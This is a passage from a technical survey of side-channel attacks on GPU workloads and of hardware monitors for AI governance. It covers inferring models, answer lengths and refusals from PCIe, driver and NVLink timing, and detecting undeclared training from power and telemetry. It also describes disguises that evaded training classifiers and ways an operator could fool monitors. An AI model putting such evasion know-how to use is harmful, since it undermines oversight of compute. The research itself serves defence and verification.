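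This attack wouldn't work on an encrypted PCIe link. NVIDIA's bulk copies and IDE both use AES-GCM, which combines the key with a number that changes for every message. NVIDIA's channels increase this number after each encryption, so the same weights sent twice produce different ciphertext. HyperTheft could still matter for a model that runs some layers on the CPU, because those layers' results would pass through the host's encrypted memory. Deterministic encryption of a GPU's own memory would raise the same concern if an observer could reach the memory bus.

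### Recovering an architecture from encrypted traffic

None of these studies reconstructs an unknown network from the sizes, timing and direction of encrypted PCIe transfers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites DeepSniffer and Hermes as proof that bus snooping can reveal a model, and says encryption makes this "more challenging". It warns that an attacker could use the remaining metadata and timing to infer what a computation is doing, but it does not try to identify a model. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists side-channel leakage while a language model generates text as an open problem.

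The earlier reconstruction methods all need either information that confidential computing hides, such as kernel code, or information that never crosses the link, such as the addresses and volume of memory-bus traffic.

Kernel times could still help with closed-set identification. EZClone relied on named kernels, so repeating its test with unnamed ones on an encrypted link would show how much the times alone reveal. The test would have to include CUDA graphs, because an observer who sees only the start and end of a replayed graph learns only its total time. In Hunt and colleagues' experiment, the total revealed almost nothing about the image. It might reveal more about the model, since a larger network generally takes longer to run, but a small model with a large batch could take as long as a large model with a small one.

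## Inferring another user's transfers from contention

The observers in earlier sections recorded traffic with a probe or privileged software. A program that only shares a server with the victim has neither, so it relies on contention, the delay that the victim's traffic causes in the program's own transfers. By timing a small transfer thousands of times a second, the program builds a rough record of when the victim was moving data. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because encrypted packets still use bandwidth on the link.

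### Timing a shared PCIe link

Tan, Wan and colleagues, in *Invisible Probe* (2021), used a network card to spy on a GPU attached to the same PCIe switch. A PCIe receiver reports its free buffer space to the sender, which holds its packets until there is room. When the GPU fills the link between the switch and the CPU, the network card's packets wait.

The card supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets another computer read the server's memory without involving its CPU. The attacker repeatedly reads the same four bytes, waiting for each reply before sending the next request. Each read took about 1.3 microseconds when the link was quiet and 9.6 microseconds while the GPU was exchanging a large array with the CPU.

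These delays revealed 98.97 per cent of a user's keystrokes, because each keystroke makes the GPU redraw part of the screen. They also showed which of 100 webpages the user had opened, with 96.31 per cent accuracy.

In another experiment, the victim trained a neural network with TensorFlow, which sends data to the GPU for each operation. Different networks therefore produce different sequences of delays. Tan and colleagues' classifier performs closed-set identification, assigning the whole recording to one of ten models they had already profiled. They suggest that an attacker could also work out the operations and then the network's structure, but their classifier doesn't do this.

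Side, Yao and Zhang, in *LockedDown* (2022), studied an attacker who shares the victim's GPU and therefore its PCIe link. Their attack program repeatedly copies data to the GPU and times each copy. Contention is easier to measure when the link is nearly full, but ordinary copies used only about 30 per cent of its capacity. This is because NVIDIA's software first moves the data into page-locked memory (memory that the operating system won't relocate). Putting the data there from the start raised usage to more than 77 per cent.

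The program identified websites with up to 95.2 per cent accuracy in ordinary browsers and 90.6 per cent in Tor, a browser designed for anonymity. Two cooperating programs in separate virtual machines also used the delays to pass hidden messages at up to 90 kilobits per second. *LockedDown* includes no attack on neural networks, so it shows only that a program can measure and classify a neighbour's activity.

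Side and colleagues argue that the arrangement in *Invisible Probe* may be very uncommon, because GPUs nearly always have their own lanes to the CPU. This is reasonable for the desktop machines they describe, but Tan and colleagues point to a deep-learning server with eight GPUs, four solid-state drives and a fast network card, whose processor provides only three full-width PCIe connections. Such a server needs switches, though the attacker's device must still share one with the victim's.

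### Contention in host memory

Two GPUs can affect each other even without a shared switch. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put the attacker and victim on separate GPUs with separate PCIe connections and no NVLink. The GPUs still shared a memory controller, the circuit through which the processor reaches the host's memory.

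The attacker allocates a page-locked buffer in host memory and runs a GPU kernel that reads it one location at a time. The kernel times the reads with the GPU's clock. It needs no administrator rights or performance counters, and never accesses the victim's data.

The delays depend on how many pages of host memory the victim accesses. A page is a small block of memory, often 4 KB. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks every page a device accesses and translates the device's addresses into physical ones. It keeps recent translations in a small cache and looks up any others in tables in host memory. A victim that accesses many pages probably causes many of these lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads.

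To separate this effect from bandwidth, Song and colleagues kept the victim's transfer rate at 4 GB per second and varied the amount of memory it used. Reusing a small region had almost no effect on the attacker's read time. Spreading the same traffic over a large region added about 80 nanoseconds. The delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MiB, then levelled off. They summarise the relationship as:

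- signal ≈ *k* × bandwidth × *f*(footprint)

The footprint is the amount of distinct host memory the victim touches, and *k* is a constant. *f* is close to zero when the footprint is small, so bandwidth matters only when the footprint is large enough. Each extra gigabyte per second of bandwidth added about 1 nanosecond with an 8 MiB footprint and 3.8 nanoseconds with a 128 MiB footprint.

Turning the IOMMU off removed the signal, and turning it back on restored it. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the setting may also change other parts of the data path.

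The signal also depends on the direction of the transfer. Writes from the victim's GPU to host memory slowed the attacker's reads, while transfers from the host to the GPU changed read latency by no more than 3 nanoseconds at any footprint. The attacker therefore misses most weight loading, the transfer most closely related to a model's size.

Even the footprint is hard to infer precisely. A classifier choosing among five footprints was right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and it confused the three largest with one another. These estimates are far too imprecise for the size equations used on dedicated accelerators.

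### Estimating output length and detecting refusals

Song and colleagues tested the method on language models that keep some of their weights in host memory. These models send intermediate results back to the host while they generate text, so the attacker's read time rises when an answer begins and falls when it ends. Because longer answers take longer to generate, the attacker can learn the relationship between time and length from one run of the victim program and use it to estimate answer lengths in a fresh run.

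Song and colleagues report a headline rank correlation of 0.99 between the estimated and true lengths. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the attacker ordered the answers perfectly by length, though the token counts could still be wrong. Individual results ranged from 0.95 to 0.998 across five models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

In these tests, Song and colleagues set the length of each answer in advance. When a model could stop on its own, with a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The method usually sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a simple measure of how busy the victim was.

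The same durations can suggest whether a model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. Song and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on answers. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Result on fresh runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.955 on one run with 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.65 and 0.82 on two runs, third failed |
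| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Chance on one run, two failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion | No usable difference in duration |

Mistral refused only 2 of 22 prompts and answered the rest at full length, so the best score comes from the smallest model and a single run.

This attack measures activity but doesn't reconstruct or identify the model. It works best when the attacker has already calibrated it on the same model.

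### Where the attack fails

The correlation of 0.99 covers only runs in which the attacker could tell where each answer began and ended. Across the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine fresh runs. In the other three, the attacker's program missed more than half the requests or split them into too many pieces. One cause is drift in the normal read time, which moved by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute on the workstation, while text generation added only about 6 nanoseconds.

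The attack also requires requests to arrive one at a time. The attacker's program merged requests that were a second or less apart. When the victim handled two requests at once, the program detected only two periods of activity across 60 requests. A busy commercial service would therefore be a difficult target.

Inferring length and refusals also requires the host's memory to be under load. The attacker can create this load, but doing so uses resources and other users might notice.

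Song and colleagues then tried a more realistic target, the serving program vLLM with the LMCache add-on, which stores the KV cache in host memory. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a reading taken while the victim is active ranks above one taken while it is idle. Guessing would score 0.5. Across four configurations, including one with 48 simultaneous requests and peaks of 8.47 GB per second, the scores were between 0.495 and 0.497.

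A likely reason is that LMCache writes in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with little traffic in between. In a synthetic test, a continuous stream of 50 GB per second scored 0.85, while bursts with the same peak scored 0.54. The bursts moved much less data, so this comparison doesn't show whether the gaps or the lower average rate lowered the score. At the same average rate, steady traffic scored 0.57 and bursts 0.54.

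Another set of synthetic tests found no detectable signal below an average of about 2 GB per second. That limit comes from one session on a rented server, but on their own workstation, Song and colleagues could detect a model with 1.5 billion parameters that sent less than 1 GB per second to the host.

### Two ways to block the signal

The more complete defence is to give users who don't trust each other separate memory controllers. On a server with two processors, a victim added 336 nanoseconds to a normal read time of 845 when using the attacker's controller, but only 0.3 nanoseconds when using the other one. The defence requires a server with more than one controller and a way to assign users to them. Song and colleagues didn't measure how it affects performance.

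The other defence is footprint flattening, in which the victim touches extra memory as padding to keep its footprint constant. This made it harder for an attacker to tell a small footprint from a large one, even after retraining on the protected traffic. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 without padding to 0.70 with 64 MiB of padding and 0.47 with 256 MiB, which is no better than guessing.

A constant footprint isn't enough by itself, because bandwidth still affects the delays. To hide the length of an answer, the victim would presumably also have to keep sending dummy traffic after the answer ended, much as Telekine does with its fixed schedule. Song and colleagues haven't measured the overhead of flattening on a real service, so they don't claim it is low.

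### Identifying language models from driver delays

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identified language models by timing NVIDIA's driver instead of a link. The attack ran on the GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. The attacker and victim had separate GPU partitions, created with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature meant to isolate users from each other, but both partitions relied on the same driver.

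When a program on the GH200's GPU reads data from CPU memory 256 times, the hardware notifies the driver, which copies a 64 KB page containing the data into GPU memory. The attacker triggers this process, then counts how many more reads it can make before the page moves. The count is normally 20 to 30, but it rises if the driver is busy with the victim's requests.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded 100 traces from each of 20 language models. Their best classifier identified the model about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. When they trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, which had a different driver version, accuracy was 72 per cent. The second test is a better guide to how the method would work on an unfamiliar machine. Both tests were closed-set, meaning the classifier only had to choose among models it had been trained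 on.

The test across providers used features from the burst of activity as a model loads, so an attacker who arrived later would miss them.

*PAGE404* also describes a method for estimating prompt length, but the method estimates the total number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. It finds where a shutdown pattern begins in the trace and converts the elapsed time into a token count. The average error was 4.6 tokens, but the test covered only 20 prompts on one small model, Gemma 3 1B, processing one request at a time. A service that keeps its program running between requests might not produce the shutdown pattern.

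NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and users who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require a shared NVLink. They suggested giving each partition its own counters and isolating its use of the driver, but didn't test either measure.

### Contention between GPUs

*Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) first showed that four scientific programs caused visibly different patterns of delay on an NVLink connection. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, developed this into a full identification attack.

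The spy program repeatedly copies 256 bytes between two GPUs and times each copy. Even a 4-byte transfer by the victim could add more than 10 per cent to the copying time. The victim ran one of 18 programs. Eight of them simulated molecules, and the other ten trained neural networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50.

The table gives the best F1 scores, out of 100. F1 combines how often the classifier was right when it named a program with the share of that program's examples it found.

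| System | GPUs used | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 server | 2 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| P100 server | 4 | 88.0 | 95.4 |
| P100 server | 8 | 82.3 | 90.9 |
| V100 cloud server | 2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| V100 cloud server | 4 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| V100 cloud server | 8 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

The last column adds NVIDIA's performance counters, which on these systems included other users' NVLink traffic. The driver can restrict access to the counters. When the attacker and victim were in separate virtual machines, the attacker couldn't cause contention and had to use only the counters.

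*NVBleed* is another case of closed-set identification, and its scores cover all 18 programs, so they don't show how well it separates the ten neural networks from one another. The researchers leave recovering layer settings to future work. They tested only the first two generations of NVLink, and the attack may be harder on the much faster links in newer systems.

Jain and colleagues consider timing attacks of this kind limited to coarse properties such as a model's size or architecture. These six studies recovered even less, since none reconstructed an architecture that wasn't already on a list. An earlier attack on NVIDIA's DGX servers came closer to reconstructing one. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a program on one GPU recovered the number of neurons in a network running on another. That attack used the GPUs' caches rather than contention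 for a link.

### What a direct tap would add

A tap on the victim's PCIe link would record each transfer's size, direction and time directly, and would show which GPU the traffic belonged to. It wouldn't have to share a switch or memory controller with the victim, create extra load or correct for drift.

In one of Song and colleagues' measurements, the victim received about 8 GB of weights per second from the host and sent back about 1 GB per second. Their timing method responded only to the smaller flow. A tap would record both flows, as well as LMCache's bursts, which the timing method couldn't detect.

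A tap might reveal roughly how many weights a model keeps in host memory. A 14-billion-parameter model running on the SGLang serving program received about 58 GB per second while generating text. Song and colleagues also report an SGLang victim that produced 3.06 tokens per second. If both figures describe the same set-up, the host sent about 19 GB per token. If the software sent each weight once per token, the model would be at least that large.

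But a tap can't measure work that causes no transfers, such as calculations with weights already in GPU memory. The timing method has the same limitation. When Song and colleagues ran a kernel that kept the GPU's processors busy without using host memory, the attacker could barely distinguish it from an idle GPU.

A PCIe tap would also miss traffic between GPUs on NVLink, which *NVBleed* measures, and activity that stays inside the host. In *PAGE404*, the attacker could tell which of 25 CPU benchmark programs the victim was running with up to 89 per cent accuracy. Those programs never used the GPU, but their memory operations delayed the shared driver. Detecting computation inside the GPU requires a different signal, such as its power consumption.

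## Telling training from inference by power and telemetry

A GPU uses more power when it is computing, so a power meter can detect work that causes no PCIe transfers. Two studies from 2026 used power and other simple measurements to tell whether a GPU was training a model. Neither tried to recover the model's architecture, because many existing and proposed rules depend on how much computation goes into training, not on how the layers are arranged.

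The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how one country could check that another's known data centres aren't carrying out a large training run. Inspectors would account for how the chips had been used, then show that too few chip-hours remained unexplained for a prohibited run. To do this, they need to classify each workload, for example as training, inference or something unrelated to AI, which is closed-set identification with only two or three options.

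### The pattern that training leaves

Training repeats the same cycle many times. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples, as it would during inference. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would change the network's error. The optimizer then updates the weights. In the simplest case:

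- new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as running inference on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that a developer can't avoid using energy for this extra work. But a GPU that runs inference on three times as many tokens does about the same amount of arithmetic, and a monitor usually won't know how many tokens it processed. Changes over time are therefore more informative than total energy.

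The weight update is one such change, because memory bandwidth probably limits its speed, leaving the GPU's processors less active than during the forward and backward passes. When many GPUs train one model, they also exchange gradients in every cycle, and their power use drops during the exchange. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with computation taking up 55 to 80 per cent of it. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second at the end of a training iteration.

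### Nine counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which lets software read a GPU's built-in sensors and counters. Once a second, they recorded nine values:

- how busy the GPU and its memory were, and how much memory was in use
- power and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processors and memory
- the rates at which the GPU sent and received data over PCIe

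Only the two PCIe rates can be measured on the external link. The other signals come from inside the GPU, although an outside meter could also measure power. Rahman and Tajdari report no test using the PCIe rates alone, so their results don't show how well a monitor on the link would perform.

The paper describes 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 that didn't involve machine learning, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. (One of its tables lists 16 in the last group.) Of the training workloads, 59 were disguised as something else. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200.

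Rahman and Tajdari divided each recording into short windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to classify whether the workload was machine learning. If it was, they used a second forest to classify whether it was training. They excluded absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the second forest's inputs so that it wouldn't just learn the levels typical of particular models or GPUs.

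Those levels would be a poor way to identify training anyway. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. About 35 per cent fell within the range for training. Prefill, when a language model processes its prompt, matched training especially closely.

The table shows how accuracy depended on what the classifier had already seen.

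| What was new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The run | 98.2% |
| The workload, undisguised | 97.6% on average |
| The model of GPU | 100% on eight of nine models |
| The type of disguise | 95.2% on average |
| The type of disguise, including those designed with knowledge of the classifier | 92.2% on average |

For the first result, Rahman and Tajdari split the runs into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated the groups. Each run's windows stayed in one group, but the training data could include other runs of the same workload. The result covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include most of the disguised ones, although they present it as a baseline for ordinary workloads.

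The classifier missed 1.1 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. At that false-alarm rate, a monitor that checked a GPU every 30 seconds would wrongly flag it about 88 times a day if it never trained anything. A practical monitor would have to combine many windows before raising an alarm. Combining windows would help less if the errors were concentrated in a few workloads, because an operator who ran one of them all day would keep triggering alarms.

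The classifier transferred well to the B200 after training on the other eight GPU models. The paper gives its accuracy there as both 99.4 and 99.8 per cent. These figures appear to cover only undisguised workloads, which would explain why they are higher than the overall result. Like EZClone, the classifier was much less reliable on an unfamiliar GPU after training on only one GPU model. Classifiers trained on a consumer card were often less than 50 per cent accurate on data-centre cards.

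Disguises were a greater problem than new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 types of disguise over five rounds, adding each round's examples to the classifier's training data before the next. The disguises varied how hard the GPU worked, reduced its memory use, imitated other programs or mixed training with inference. The classifier detected every type it had trained on. In the last round, the designers of the disguises could examine the previous classifier, and detection of the two unseen types fell to 87 per cent and 43 per cent. The type detected less often combined small weight updates with a lot of inference.

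All these results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could return false values or replay readings from a permitted workload. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a real system would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protection for the monitoring software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider what a verifier could do without trusting the host or the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU computational puzzles and times the answers. The response times can indicate how heavily other programs are using the GPU, but not whether they are training a model.

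An outside power meter would be harder to fool than the GPU's own counters. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those from a smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. With ordinary machine-learning and scientific workloads, the whole computer used 68 to 80 watts more than NVML reported for the GPU. With several of the disguises, the gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts because they kept the CPU busy, and the GPU's counters don't measure that work.

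### A current probe on the power cables

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the auxiliary power cables of one H200 card instead of using the GPU's counters. Manufacturers call these PCIe power cables, but they carry no data, and a monitor on the PCIe data link wouldn't have this signal. An inspector could own the probe and read it without the operator's help, but would need access to each card.

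The probe measured rapid changes in the current, not its steady level, and recorded ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp used 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each one during inference and three kinds of training:

- full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights
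- gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches before each update

The main dataset had 930 recordings, ten for each of 68 AI workloads and 25 non-AI workloads. A two-stage random forest classified them as training, inference or non-AI. It was 97 per cent accurate on language models not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

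Most of the useful information was at low frequencies. With only 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still about 95 per cent, so a slower, cheaper probe might be enough. Operators might also find it easier to accept. Both classification studies cite a 2022 attack by Maia and colleagues, who worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. An inspector's fast probe could therefore collect architectural information that the inspector didn't need. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test whether reducing the sampling rate would prevent this.

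They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the examples they report. In three of the four cases, a classifier trained on the other three disguises detected the remaining one at least 99 per cent of the time. The exception was again a mixture of small weight updates and inference, which the classifier detected 48 to 88 per cent of the time. The updates took up only about 1 per cent of each five-second recording, so they had little effect on features averaged over the whole recording.

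Gargiulo and Kulp added what they call a rescue rule, which searches for a single weight update instead. It first calculates the strength of the current's fluctuations throughout the recording, then finds the quietest 20 milliseconds:

- depth of dip = 1 − (average strength in the quietest 20 milliseconds ÷ median strength)

If the strength falls from 10 units to 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which was typical of this disguise. The rule relabels a recording from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the signal's power during the dip is below 10 kHz. The threshold was between 0.31 and 0.47 in different versions of the test. The frequency condition is needed because an idle GPU is also quiet, but its remaining noise is mostly at higher frequencies.

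The rule raised detection of the hardest disguise to between 98 and 100 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that it caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it caused a few on recordings they hadn't used to set it. They also designed the rule after learning which disguise their classifier missed, so the improvement may not carry over to new disguises.

A larger gap is that the inference recordings contain only forward passes over whole inputs, like prefill, and not the token-by-token decoding that produces a chatbot's answer. Memory bandwidth usually limits decoding, as it does the weight update, so a switch between prefill and decoding could cause a dip similar to the one the rule detects. The probe's false-alarm rate on a commercial service is unknown until someone tests it on a GPU that is answering real requests.

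The probe's results look slightly better than NVML's on the hardest disguise, but the studies used different models, hardware and versions of the disguise. The NVML study's average on unseen disguises was 92.2 or 95.2 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2 per cent, which was the study's overall accuracy.

### Training runs that use many GPUs

Frontier models train on thousands of GPUs, while Gargiulo and Kulp used one and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight in one machine. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training across several GPUs, even when the classifier had not been trained on that type of disguise. They say the classifier learned to recognise the exchange of data over NVLink, but none of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have relied on indirect effects, such as changes in power or utilisation.

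A large training run may be easier to detect from a whole building's power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the training cycle changed a single busy A100's power reading by only about 0.4 per cent. The signal should be much stronger in a large job, because thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange gradients.

The training cycle's length varies as GPUs overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency can fail. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a standard test detected 98 per cent of training runs with a steady cycle, but only 59 per cent when the frequency drifted by about 0.1 Hz. They divided the power record into overlapping 16-second segments and looked for a strong frequency that changed gradually from one segment to the next. With five minutes of data, this method detected at least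 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

The meter had to take at least two readings a second. Detection fell to 33 per cent at one reading a second, which is too slow to capture a cycle that repeats about once a second. Rahman and Tajdari also read their counters once a second, so their classifier probably relied on slower changes rather than individual training cycles.

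Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but 87 per cent of the runs that used it triggered an alarm within a day. In a small experiment, training a model to the same standard with this disguise took 93 per cent more computation.

These detection rates come entirely from simulated data. The training model draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with a real service. They warn that servers dedicated to prefill, or large batches of offline inference, could produce a similar cycle and trigger false alarms. Energy storage between the GPUs and the meter could also smooth the signal, and operators may install it just to protect the grid.

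Network traffic between machines is another signal. *LLMPrism* (2025) groups GPUs into training jobs by recording which ones exchange data over about a minute. This works because GPUs in one job communicate only with each other. The method doesn't need packet contents, but it can't detect traffic inside a machine. It was designed for platforms that already run training jobs, so it doesn't show that network traffic can distinguish training from inference.

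### Whether training and inference will stay separable

In April 2026, before either classification study appeared, Ansari warned in a taxonomy of governance mechanisms that training and inference workloads might become harder to tell apart as they "converge architecturally". Ansari cited earlier classifiers that had identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but noted that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Ansari also found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use.

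The later studies begin to fill both gaps, and their results suggest that current training and inference workloads are still easy to tell apart when nobody disguises them. Ansari offers no measurements showing that the signals are converging. Training and inference can also produce different signals on the same architecture, because training currently requires a backward pass and a weight update.

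The share of time spent on training could change, though. A system that answered users' questions and occasionally updated its weights would resemble the disguises that were hardest for both classifiers to detect, even if its operator had nothing to hide. Rahman and Tajdari tested a version of this, called online learning. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads detected it 57 per cent of the time. One trained on other disguises detected it every time, so the signal was detectable given suitable training examples.

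Reinforcement learning would be a more important test, but neither study lists it among its workloads. A language model can spend much of this training generating text, so a monitor might correctly classify most individual windows as inference and still miss that the whole job was training.

Scher and Thiergart already doubted in 2024 that power readings could reliably classify workloads if a government was trying to deceive inspectors. They thought temporary access to the operator's code might help by providing correctly labelled examples from the same data centre. They considered it more promising to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, leaving enough for the text of questions and answers but too little to exchange gradients efficiently. This limit would constrain large training runs without requiring a classifier to recognise them.

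Even a perfect classifier might not give regulators the information they care about. Ansari argued in *Beyond Training* (September 2026) that developers increasingly improve a model's abilities after training, by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools and memory. A monitor would correctly label that work as inference, and a limit on training would not apply to it.

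## What a governance monitor could learn from the link alone

Power readings show how hard an accelerator is working, but not what data enters or leaves it. A monitor on the accelerator's external link would measure that data. In *Part II* of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a monitor that all of the accelerator's data would have to pass through. A flexHEG could let a developer prove how it had used its accelerators without handing over its code or models.

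### The interlock

A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small chip that measures what the accelerator does and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the hardware, either by showing signs of tampering or by permanently disabling the accelerator. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne add an "interlock" on the main data path, so that all data and instructions entering the accelerator must pass through it.

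The interlock could be part of the accelerator chip, a chiplet beside it, part of the HBM, or a separate component that relays network traffic. It has to handle more data the closer it is to the accelerator's processors. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's traffic at about 3 TB per second to HBM, 900 GB per second over NVLink and 128 GB per second over PCIe. Ansari found no published work on how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

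Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option for outside developers is a replacement network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects accelerators to other servers. In many servers, though, the host sends weights and kernel launches straight to the GPU, bypassing the NIC. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the NIC could read the GPU's memory directly, and that the host or GPU could report each operation to it. But a skilled attacker might fake the memory reads, because they travel through several other components. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked other companies' devices from making such reads.

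A governance monitor could measure an accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power consumption. A NIC would normally carry only the network traffic. Measuring the other four requires access to the accelerator or a separate sensor.

The interlock would see plaintext, either because it encrypts data leaving the enclosure or because it reads the data from a buffer. The guarantee processor needs the actual numbers because it may check the accelerator's work by recalculating a random sample of results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power for this. To protect the operator's secrets, their design would keep the data inside the enclosure and release only a signed certificate that the accelerator followed the rules. The operator would have to trust that nobody could extract the weights from the device.

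Recording every operation may also be harder than they expect. They estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels per second and that each takes 1 KB to describe, so the log would grow by 10 KB per second. But when Asad and Grunseid imitated a language model generating tokens, the GPU ran about 181 kernels in 2.6 milliseconds, or roughly 68,000 per second. At 1 KB each, the log would grow by 68 MB per second, although software could shorten it by describing repeated sequences only once.

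A simpler monitor could record only link metadata, without decrypting the traffic. It would reveal much less, but operators would have less reason to object to it.

### How a monitor differs from an attacker

Researchers acting as attackers developed most of the methods in earlier sections. A monitor would have several advantages over an attacker but would face a more difficult opponent.

| | Attacker | Governance monitor |
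|---|---|---|
| Time on the link | Often limited, and may miss start-up | Permanent |
| Calibration | On the attacker's own hardware | On known workloads, run on the monitored machine |
| Information at the start | Little or none about the model | A declaration from the operator |
| Goal | Recover enough detail to copy the model | Check whether the traffic fits the declaration |
| The other side | Usually runs ordinary software | Knows about the monitor and controls the software |

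Calibration on the same machine would avoid the loss of accuracy that EZClone had on an unfamiliar GPU. A declaration helps even more, because the monitor can predict the traffic and look for differences instead of searching every possible architecture. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to power measurements from an H200.

The operator's control of the software weakens both advantages. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. An AI operator could similarly send one pattern of traffic during calibration and another afterwards. An operator who could see the monitor's verdicts could also keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed.

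Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the details of the check secret, but doubt that this would work against a state. They also suggest storing old logs and checking them again whenever the method improves. That might deter an operator who fears being caught later, but not one who is ready to break the rules openly.

An operator's software can add dummy transfers and delay or split real ones, but it still has to send the data the workload needs. If a monitor covers every link, the volume it measures is therefore an upper limit on the amount of real data sent. This limit applies to bytes, not parameters, because the operator can compress the data before sending it.

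A monitor that could send data might learn more than a passive one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that such a monitor could check whether most of a cluster's memory holds particular data, such as random numbers. If the random numbers filled nearly all the memory, they would leave no room for an undeclared model. The operator would have to interrupt normal work for the check.

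### Two transformers of the same size

The volume of data loaded is the most obvious thing to measure, but two very different models can have the same volume. A transformer's number of parameters is approximately:

- parameters = 12 × layers × width²

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. In a standard design, the attention part of each layer has four square matrices with width² weights each, and the feed-forward part has two matrices with 4 × width² weights each, for a total of 12 × width² weights per layer. The formula leaves out smaller items, such as the table that converts tokens into numbers, and many recent models have somewhat different proportions.

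Suppose one model has 32 layers of width 4,096 and another has 128 layers of width 2,048. Halving the width makes each layer a quarter of the size, and the second model has four times as many layers.

| | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 128 layers, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6,442,450,944 | 6,442,450,944 |
| Total at 16 bits each | 12.9 GB | 12.9 GB |
| Square matrices | 128 of 33.6 MB | 512 of 8.4 MB |
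| Feed-forward matrices | 64 of 134.2 MB | 256 of 33.6 MB |

A monitor that measured only the total size of the copies couldn't tell the wide model from the narrow one. If the software copied one matrix at a time, the individual sizes would distinguish the models, even if the layers were loaded in random order. But a single copy wouldn't be enough, because a 33.6 MB matrix could be a square matrix from the wide model or a feed-forward matrix from the narrow one. The monitor would have to count the copies of each size.

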